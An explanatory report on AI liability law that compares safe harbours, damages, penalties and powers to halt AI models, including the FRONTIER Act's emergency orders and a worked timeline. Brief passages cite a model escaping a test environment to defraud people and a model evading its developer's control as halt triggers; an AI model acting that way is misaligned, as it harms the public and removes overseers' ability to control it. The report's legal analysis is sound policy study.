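# Liability safe harbours and the power to halt AI systems

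## Damages, penalties and orders to stop

In AI law, a liability safe harbour is a rule that spares a developer some legal consequence for its past conduct if it followed recognised safety practices. A power to halt allows a regulator or a court to make a developer suspend, restrict or withdraw an AI system that is dangerous now, even if the developer did nothing wrong. Whether one law can contain both depends on which legal consequence each provision affects, and this is easy to confuse because everyday words such as "liability" and "enforcement" each cover several consequences.

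In the United States, two bills from 2026 would create new powers to halt AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give one to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give one to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Other bills and laws offer relief to firms that comply or submit to an audit. An early version of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume reasonable care if a designated private body had certified the model, according to BillTrack50. Oklahoma already exempts companies with reasonable data safeguards from certain civil penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure*.

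### Paying a victim and paying the state

Damages are money that a defendant pays to someone it harmed. The injured person or company brings the claim. In a negligence suit, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable party would have done, and thereby caused a loss. Under strict liability, a maker can lose even if it was careful, provided the claimant shows that a defect in the product caused the injury. Warranty claims rest on a promise about the product, stated or implied. A Senate discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would allow all three kinds of claim against AI developers. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*, lists the losses the draft would cover, including property damage, physical injury, harm to reputation and psychological anguish.

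Legislators can make a claim easier or harder to win without changing the amount at stake. Under the same draft, a claimant would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that, since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

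A civil penalty, which EU law calls an administrative fine, is money paid to the state for breaking a rule. A government lawyer, often an attorney general, asks for it and must prove the breach, but does not have to show that anyone was harmed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that failed to publish its safety framework could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The fine itself does not compensate victims, such as a hospital that lost its records to an attacker. The public benefits only indirectly, to the extent that the prospect of paying makes firms obey.

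Damages and penalties both respond to past events. Damages require a loss, though under strict liability they may not require misconduct, while a penalty requires a breach but no loss. Penalties can also enforce other orders. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order to suspend a model, even if the developer had broken no rule before the order arrived.

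### Orders from a court and orders from an agency

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as one of seven factors that shape any AI rule. Damages and penalties prevent some harm, because firms that expect to pay take more care. But they don't directly stop a system that is already running and will soon hurt someone. For that, the law uses what this report calls a halt order, a binding order from a court or an agency to suspend, restrict, withdraw or recall a model or system.

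An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Private claimants and the government can both ask for one, often in the same lawsuit as a claim for money. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) covers a New York bill on intimate deepfakes. Under the bill, the person depicted could seek compensatory damages and punitive damages (an extra sum meant to punish) for the image already in circulation, along with an injunction to keep it from circulating further.

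American courts can grant a preliminary injunction before trial under a four-part test that the Supreme Court stated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The claimant must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Showing only a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law interrupts dangerous systems. The test concerns future harm, but its first element also requires a legal wrong, so a claimant with no good claim will ordinarily get no injunction, however dangerous the product. The order primarily protects the claimant, and it protects others only to the extent that the same conduct threatens them.

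An agency order takes effect without a judge's approval once the agency makes the finding its statute requires, and the recipient can challenge it afterwards. Perez finds such powers in almost every regulated field, including aviation and export control, but Congress does not grant them uniformly. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger may only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is not practicable.

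An agency can order an aircraft out of service without deciding who is liable for a crash, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. On 13 March 2019, days after a second crash, the Federal Aviation Administration barred US operators from flying the aircraft and barred it from US airspace. The agency acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing". The aircraft returned to service after a November 2020 directive specified the repairs, and its return did not depend on the accident investigation being finished. Other proceedings dealt with who was to blame and what anyone owed the victims' families.

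An agency that need not prove fault must still support its order with evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district court issued an injunction against it because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that the injunction had applied only to the original. Much of the cost of this precaution fell on firms that had no part in the blowout. Perez records that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

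A halt order can restrict a system without shutting it down. When the federal road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in 2023, the recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. Perez also observes that courts and agencies mostly issue halt orders after an incident, even though the legal test concerns future danger.

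One bill can contain both kinds of remedy. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

### Safe harbours, and who decides what counts as safe practice

FindLaw's *Safe Harbor* defines the term as a provision "that provides protection (as from a penalty or liability)". A safe harbour may protect against penalties, damages, or both, and its text has to specify which. Oklahoma's data-breach law protects against both, in separate ways. A company that uses reasonable safeguards and gives the required notice of a breach faces no civil penalty under the act. If someone sues it under the act, it may raise its compliance as an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the defendant proves it. Liability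 relief is the general term for such protections, including immunities, presumptions and caps on what a defendant must pay.

Every safe harbour needs a list of practices that earn its protection. A legislature can write the list itself, usually in loose terms such as Oklahoma's "reasonable safeguards", which leave a court to decide later what was reasonable. It can also refer to a standards body's detailed norms or give the job to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days, and to review them every year. Those frameworks are a developer's documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also explain how the developer incorporates widely accepted industry practice, so the companies' own practices would help shape the standard by which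 others judge them.

The duties apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The bill identifies these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, so the duties would not cover a dangerous model trained with less. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

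A licensed or designated auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), can also do the recognising. The term means different things in the two main American texts. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final wording of California's SB 813, which defines an IVO as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one under SB 813, but the FRONTIER Act would require it of the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years.

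The federal bill also separates two kinds of checks that people often call "audits". A yearly compliance audit checks whether a large developer kept the commitments in its own framework. An IVO's assessment evaluates whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as risk mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could pass the compliance audit with a poor framework, so how much a safe harbour for "passing an audit" improves safety depends greatly on which check it requires.

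Auditors paid by the companies they audit may not be impartial. SB 813 permits payment at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of losing the licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models that the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. Lawsuits would add little discipline, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except where someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This safe harbour protects the auditor and does not change the developer's liability.

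### The compliant developer

A hypothetical case shows how one remedy can be justified when another is not. A developer trains a frontier model and adopts a safety framework that the industry and its regulator accept. It runs the tests the framework requires, including tests of whether the model can help with hacking, and the results fall below the framework's danger threshold. An outside auditor approves the work, and the developer releases the model. Three months later, security researchers connect the model to a set of software tools that nobody had thought to try and show that it can give serious help with a cyberattack. Nobody hid anything, and the original tests were the best available.

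The developer should not be fined on the present facts, because a penalty needs a broken rule and so far there is none. A fine for missing what the accepted tests could not detect would punish bad luck and give the next developer no instruction it could follow, even though a firm safe from penalties has little reason to look beyond the checklist. If the developer learns of the new evidence and does not report it where the law requires, that would be a new breach, and a fine could follow regardless of the earlier audit.

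**Should victims be able to sue?** Suppose an attacker has already used the model against a hospital. The hospital's loss is the same whether the developer was careful or careless. In a negligence suit, the clean audit would help the developer but would not necessarily decide the case, because SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such an action. Under strict liability, the developer's care would not matter, but the hospital would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the loss. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI would not help the hospital much, since the developer would blame the human attacker.

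Supporters of liability relief argue that developers cannot plan around a standard that is set only in hindsight, and that protection from suits would encourage more of them to undergo audits. Opponents reply that relief leaves the hospital to bear the loss, although it had no say in the tests and could not improve them. Agreeing that the developer deserves no fine does not settle who should bear that loss.

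**Should the model be stopped?** The developer's good record is little help in answering this, because the audit describes the model as tested at release and the researchers' evidence is newer. The decision depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can get elsewhere, how many people they could hurt and how soon, and whether a narrower measure would be enough, such as cutting off the dangerous tools or limiting some uses to vetted customers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would require a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many serious cyberattacks fall short of that, so the answer may still be no. If the danger does reach the threshold, the developer's innocence is not a reason to leave the model running.

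A lawmaker could thus exempt this developer from the fine alone, or from both the fine and the hospital's lawsuit, and still have the model stopped. Other cases call for different remedies. A developer that skips a required audit but releases a harmless model deserves a fine, but there is no victim to compensate and no danger to halt. A developer that repairs its model the day after the attack may still owe the hospital money, but there is no longer a reason to order a halt.

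## Ways the law relieves developers who follow safety practices

A legislature has four main ways to reward a developer for following recognised safety practices. Immunity blocks a claim altogether. An affirmative defence lets the claim go ahead but defeats it if the developer proves it qualifies for the defence. A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume something in the developer's favour, such as that it took reasonable care, until the claimant disproves it. A reduction leaves the developer liable but lowers the amount it pays.

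That order is only roughly strongest to weakest, because an immunity against one narrow kind of claim can be worth less than a presumption that applies to every claim. The value of the relief also depends on which claims it covers, what the developer must do to earn it, who has to prove what, and how the developer can lose it. Whether the relief blocks injunctions also matters for the power to halt. Legislators sometimes write that a firm shall not be "liable" and leave courts to decide whether that also bars an order to stop.

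### Immunity in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to write safety and security standards for frontier developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the branch of law that includes negligence and strict liability) for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The scheme is voluntary, and a developer that stayed out would still face ordinary liability.

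The immunity would prevent a hospital from suing a certified developer whose model was used to attack it, although the hospital could still sue the attacker. It would not protect a developer whose model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people, because Ball thinks tort law should apply in that case. Developers would also remain liable under statutes such as those on consumer protection and civil rights.

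A developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. The private body could withdraw protection from a developer that stopped complying. The commission could revoke the private body's licence for negligent oversight, and every developer the body had certified would then lose protection at once. This is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since a disaster caused by one company's badly supervised model could end the others' immunity too. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument", and a commission might hesitate to use it if most of the industry had chosen the same certifier.

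He does not specify who would have to prove gross negligence. If the claimant has to show it at the start, without access to the developer's records, few suits will get past that stage. If the developer has to disprove it, the two sides may still end up arguing about the quality of its safety work, which would cost nearly as much as an ordinary negligence suit.

Ball does not discuss injunctions either. An American claimant normally needs a good legal claim to get a preliminary injunction, so an immunity that removes the tort claim would probably remove the private injunction too. A government order based on a separate statute would still be available. But the commission in this plan could not issue one, since its main powers are to license, investigate and de-license certifiers, and Ball would deny it broad authority to make rules. A legislature that adopted the plan and wanted a power to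 halt AI systems would have to create it elsewhere.

The paper also offers weaker versions. Immunity could apply only to incidents below some limit, for example $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the limit, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Courts usually assess the damage in the lawsuit that immunity would prevent, so the statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate it first. Alternatively, the presumption could replace immunity for all tort claims, though Ball thinks some developers might then decline to take part.

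As introduced, SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would spare frontier developers liability for "critical harms", such as mass casualties, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A damage limit like the one in Ball's weaker version would instead withdraw protection in these cases. The Illinois bill also requires less of developers, who could qualify with documents they wrote themselves. Read literally, the bar on liability applies to harm that has already happened, so a court might still be able to order a developer to stop before harm occurs.

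The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed auditors is more generous than either of these. In the U.S. House text, it bars claims under both federal and state law, provided only that the auditor held a licence when it did the assessment. An auditor that later lost its licence for poor work would therefore keep its immunity for that work. The exception for wilful misconduct covers deaths and serious injuries but not property damage.

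Even a bereaved family could not, as a matter of law, establish wilful misconduct by an IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance. The family could not demand documents until the court had ruled on the IVO's motion to dismiss, although evidence of wilful misconduct would usually be in internal documents. The terms are generous, plausibly because a small audit firm could hardly take on this work if one mistake might expose it to a billion-dollar claim.

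The immunity covers "claims for loss", so it may not prevent a court from ordering an IVO to stop doing something. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in its reports, but the civil penalties in that part of the bill apply only to developers, so the main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence.

### Defences that the developer has to prove

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. An amendment dated 26 March on Open States replaced it with a scheme close to Ball's. The bill's source was Fathom, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis (2026), and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

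Under this version, the attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for three years at a time. A developer sued over personal injury or property damage would have an affirmative defence if its model was certified at the time of the injury, according to the digests on CalMatters Digital Democracy, a bill-tracking site. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "civil immunity".

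That description is fair. A defendant who raises an affirmative defence often has to prove something contestable about its own conduct, but here the developer needed only to show that its certificate was valid. The defence applied to liability in general, so it would have defeated strict liability claims as well as negligence claims, and the digest does not limit it to cases of misuse by other people. If the certifier had withdrawn the certificate, the developer would have lost protection for later injuries but not for earlier ones.

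Because so much depended on the certificate, the choice of certifier was critical. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers to be careful about who certifies that companies are making a genuine effort, and about prematurely setting expectations of what the rules should be. The digest does not mention injunctions. It is unclear how the defence would have applied to a lawsuit to prevent a future injury, because it depended on the date of an injury that had not yet occurred.

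Texas's HB 149, a 2025 law in force since 1 January 2026, also provides a defence, but only against claims brought by the state. The law prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as inciting self-harm or discriminating unlawfully, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. The defence does not affect suits for damages that victims can bring under other laws.

A defendant cannot be found liable under HB 149 if it discovered the violation itself in one of several ways, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. An internal review also counts, if the company substantially complies with the generative AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, or with a comparable recognised framework. Following a framework is therefore not enough unless the company also found the violation.

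A company that proves the defence would probably escape an injunction as well as a civil penalty, because the attorney general may seek both in one action and the defence does not distinguish between them. One could argue for a narrower reading, in which "liable" refers only to payment and a court could still forbid further violations.

The law's cure period is a more serious obstacle to a fast order. The attorney general must give the company written notice and wait sixty days before suing for an injunction or penalties, and cannot sue if the company has by then fixed the violation and confirmed this in writing. This delay does the public little harm when the violation is a paperwork fault, but a system that is encouraging people to harm themselves could continue to do so for two months, unless another Texas law offers a quicker route. A saving clause, which preserves a named power despite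 the relief, could have exempted urgent injunctions from the wait.

### Presumptions, evidence and smaller penalties

California's legislators weakened SB 813 on 1 May 2025. Under the new version, a certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

This change removed more protection than it appears to. The March version would have defeated both negligence and strict liability claims. A presumption of care adds little in a negligence suit, where the claimant already has to prove that the developer was careless, unless the court also demands stronger evidence to rebut it. It adds nothing in a strict liability suit, because the developer's care is not in dispute.

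The January 2026 version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission that would designate IVOs. A later version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, covered two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that third-party audits raise concerns that older tools, such as impact assessments, avoid. It welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed both the commission and the provisions directing the state to develop minimum and advanced standards.

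Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The law's only help for a defendant is a clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. In the wording that GovBuddy reproduces, the clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with an identified standard and does not mention the result. A developer could cite a clean report, but a claimant could also cite a report that listed faults the developer never repaired.

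The clause applies to any action alleging that an AI system caused harm, which presumably includes an action for an injunction. In such an action too, the audit would be only part of the evidence. A judge could weigh a clean audit from last year against new signs of danger and still order the developer to stop. The clause does not shift the burden of proof, and it creates no protected status that a developer could lose.

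According to commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the meaning of the phrase is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause may change little in practice, since a judge in a negligence case would probably admit evidence of a serious safety audit anyway. Its clearest effect is that a developer cannot end a case just by producing the audit. The law also protects developers who do not take part, because failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability.

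Developers will not be able to use the clause until California's Government Operations Agency identifies some standards. The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs, but an executive order of 18 September 2026 moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027. The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch".

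A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, as Mondaq explains, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. Each report must describe the limits of the audit, the repairs needed and whether the company followed its own safety standards. These duties should help a court tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. They may also help a claimant show what a developer knew and when.

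A smaller penalty is the weakest kind of relief, because the developer still loses the case. Texas sets lower penalties for violations that the company could have cured than for those it could not, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission consider a developer's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine. A smaller penalty is unlikely to interfere with a halt order, since it changes only the sum owed, and it takes nothing away from victims. But it is also a weak incentive, because a developer that doubts it will ever be fined has little reason to pay for an audit to earn a discount.

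### Developers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives developers much less protection from liability than it gives their auditors. A developer that followed its safety framework and passed every assessment would gain no defence in a suit for damages. The closest provision to a safe harbour is an exception to the ban on knowingly misleading statements in a model's transparency report, which covers statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The U.S. attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in to receive developers' reports, could seek civil penalties and an injunction enforcing compliance in the same action. The Secretary of Commerce could separately issue emergency orders.

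The bill would relieve developers of some state regulation, whether or not they follow good practice. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, states could not adopt or enforce rules that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how deployers and users use AI, protect children and set terms for the AI that state governments buy.

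Victims could very probably still sue, because ordinary negligence and product liability law applies to everyone. Complying with the federal rules might help a developer defend those suits. Ball notes that many states already give companies a defence if a federal regulator approved their product or the product met federal standards. Once federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks existed, a developer could try to rely on such a defence.

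A state liability law aimed only at frontier developers would be a harder case, because it would not be a general law. The state could argue that compensation for harm is not one of the three subjects Congress reserved. Developers might reply that if a court finds a firm careless for not hiring an outside auditor, it has in effect created a duty to hire one. That reply is weaker against strict liability, because the court does not ask what precautions the developer should have taken.

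### Strict liability for catastrophes

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, rejects safe harbours. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category whose textbook example is blasting with explosives. A developer would have to pay for a catastrophe that its model caused, no matter how careful it had been or which industry standards it had met. The bill's findings justify this on the grounds that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that a small number of companies profit from creating it.

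The bill covers only very large harms: at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months. The drafters seem to have included the twelve-month total because an AI model can do the same small harm in thousands of places. Smaller losses would stay under ordinary law, which the bill leaves in place.

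If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them, and the developers would then split the cost. Businesses and people who merely use the model would face no liability under the bill, and a developer could not shift its costs to them by contract. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others run and modify the model, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

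This bill would give developers no legal relief for following recognised safety practices, which would reduce their liability only by making a catastrophe less likely. Tough liability rules do not guarantee a power to halt a model in time, and the bill does not clearly create one. A state attorney general could sue for an injunction and for penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if critical infrastructure was involved. But the bill attaches liability to harm that has occurred and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, so a court might well refuse an injunction before a catastrophe.

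Ball and the Future of Life Institute disagree most sharply about misuse. Ball compares frontier models to telephone networks and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a customer misused its current. Tort liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. Ball argues that because intelligence underlies nearly everything people do, almost any misuse of artificial intelligence would count as foreseeable, and a developer could end up liable for a large share of society's wrongdoing.

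One weakness of the comparison is that a power company cannot tell a burglar's electricity from anyone else's, but many AI developers can watch for illicit requests and train their models to resist manipulation. Ball himself lists both among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Unlike electricity, a model can also supply skill that a criminal lacks. Ball acknowledges that the older industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. That history supports pairing immunity with binding regulation more than it supports a voluntary scheme.

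The two positions differ in principle, but a state could combine them. It could adopt the version of Ball's plan in which immunity ends at $500 million of damage and also impose strict liability above $1 billion. A certified developer would then be protected from suits over most misuse, but not from suits over a catastrophe. Losses between the two figures would fall under ordinary negligence law, with or without a presumption of care. Neither camp proposes this combination, but the two rules are logically compatible.

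### Whether relief would make developers more careful

Supporters of relief argue that it would bring developers under closer supervision than they would otherwise accept. Outside certification costs money and exposes a company's weaknesses to people outside it, so without a mandate the law has to offer an incentive. Ball doubts that even a presumption would attract every developer. California's clause offers less than a presumption, so if frontier developers commission many audits after 2027, that will be rough evidence that strong legal relief was not needed.

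A simpler approach is to make audits compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for large developers, so that the government does not need to offer immunity in exchange for participation. Supporters of immunity can still argue that a company that fears lawsuits will tell its auditor as little as possible. The bill would address this by giving auditors a right of access to records, staff and systems. Protection from lawsuits might still encourage engineers to volunteer their doubts, which a right of access will not do.

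The other main argument for relief is that it makes a developer's duties predictable. Without it, Ball warns, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first substantive standards, in whatever order cases reached court. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few would set a precedent that developers could follow. Claimants would also tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the most blameworthy one. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target regardless of its part in it.

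A closed service can always monitor its users more closely than the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Ball therefore expects that open developers would always look careless by comparison and would in effect face strict liability. These are good reasons to want clear standards in advance but weaker reasons for immunity, because an agency can publish standards and let courts treat compliance as strong evidence of care. Ball also grants that courts can adapt the law to harms as they appear, including those no standard-setter has anticipated.

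Opponents fear that protected developers would take less care. Suppose a certified developer could prevent an expected $30 million of harm from misuse by spending $10 million on a safeguard that its certifier does not require. If the developer were liable for all that harm, it would save $20 million by buying the safeguard, but with immunity it would save $10 million by not buying it. The exception for gross negligence would rarely change this, since skipping an optional safeguard is seldom grossly negligent.

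The calculation assumes that victims can sue successfully. If they recovered only a fifth of their losses, because they could not identify the model involved or prove that it caused the harm, the developer would expect to pay $6 million and would refuse the $10 million safeguard even without immunity. The effect of immunity on care therefore depends on how much victims could otherwise recover, and few AI cases have so far tested that. Certification might still do better than lawsuits if the certifier noticed that the safeguard was missing from its list and added it.

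That depends on certifiers continuing to look for gaps, but critics expect them to tick boxes instead. A developer that gets the same legal protection from an easy checklist as from a hard one will prefer the easy one. Ball hopes that competition will lead certifiers to invent better tests, and suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge them by the number of injuries and losses their clients' models cause. This measure makes sense for common harms such as fraud, but it is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, because a lax certifier's clients can go years before causing one.

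Compensating victims is the hardest problem for any strong form of relief. Ball points out that lawsuits do this badly, since only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims and the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs. By the estimate he cites, the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program delivers 85 per cent. But that programme pays injured people through an administrative process, while his own plan would remove victims' claims against the developer without creating a fund to compensate them. The person who misused the model will often be penniless or impossible to find.

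Strict liability does not guarantee that victims are paid either. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth, and the Future of Life Institute bill does not require developers to carry insurance. A legislature could add compulsory insurance to that bill, or require developers to contribute to a compensation fund as a condition of Ball's immunity. Either change would make frontier models more expensive to develop, but it would set money aside for compensation before any harm occurred.

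## Ways the law lets an authority stop a model

Immunity, presumptions and strict liability change what a developer expects to pay. To stop a model that is dangerous now, someone needs the authority to order a halt, and few AI laws give anyone that authority. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. He counted an instrument if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a developer to build in a way to halt the system.

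The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Most of their provisions apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. In California, if a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer disclose the origin of its output, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The system keeps running elsewhere. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct illegal content.

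Only the European, Vietnamese and older Korean laws cover stopping a system while it is operating. The EU act leaves this to private parties, although the European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a suspension or recall after a serious incident. Under the older Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or physical injury, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no dedicated body is ready to use it.

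The count understates the legal powers that exist. Thirteen of the forty instruments are similar state statutes on companion chatbots, and five are companies' frameworks or commitments, which could hardly contain a binding public power. Perez also leaves out general enforcement remedies, such as the injunction the Texas attorney general can seek under HB 149. Even so, no American AI law gives an agency a dedicated power to halt a dangerous model. The government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. None of the seven instruments fully sets out how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

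### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model. The Secretary would first have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

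The order could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, so it could cover an unreleased model. It could apply to any company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one, including companies too small for the bill's audit duties.

The trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk that is foreseeable and material. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers only harm that could come about through a model doing one of the following: giving someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

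Developers and the government would probably argue about what "publicly available" means. The bill excludes public information only if people can find it somewhere other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This suggests that a developer could not defend its model by arguing that a rival's dangerous model already gives the same help.

IVOs would provide some of the evidence, since they would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident. The checks that developers undergo to show good practice would therefore also help the government decide when to halt a model.

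The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary could skip the notice, but would have to explain why in writing and, after the order, promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

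A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This safeguard has a gap because section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods.

Either order would have to identify the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, and set a timeline for compliance. It would also have to state what would end the order and describe any repair that would remove the danger, though the Secretary could act even if nobody knew of one. The order could apply only to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing.

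### One order from start to finish

In the earlier example, the compliant developer's model turned out to help with cyberattacks once researchers connected it to new tools. Suppose Congress has passed the bill and the researchers' evidence now points to an impending attack that could cause more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary suspends access for everyone except vetted security firms, without giving notice first. The order could proceed as follows in 2027.

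| Date | Event | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | The developer's IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It has 72 hours to tell the Secretary |
| 1 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order | The order takes effect on service |
| 4 March | The Secretary sends the order to four congressional committees | The deadline is 3 days after issue |
| 11 March | The developer applies for a hearing | This is the last day, 10 days after service |
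| 10 April | The Secretary rules against the developer | The deadline is 30 days after the application |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order and publishes it | The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, 45 days after service |
| 16 April | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | The lawsuit does not automatically suspend the order |
| 26 April | The court sets a schedule | The deadline is 10 days after the lawsuit begins |
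| 3 May | The developer offers a new safeguard and applies for rescission | The Secretary has 14 days to answer |
| 17 May | The Secretary refuses, because the safeguard fails in testing | The refusal must state its reasons |
| 13 July | The final order lapses | The Secretary can renew it first for up to 90 days |

The developer in this example waited until the last day to apply for a hearing. If it had applied on 2 March, the Secretary would have had to decide by 1 April, and the provisional order would have lapsed seven days later unless a final order had replaced it. A prompt application can shorten the provisional halt from 45 days to 38. If the developer had never applied, the Secretary could have issued a final order as soon as the ten days had passed.

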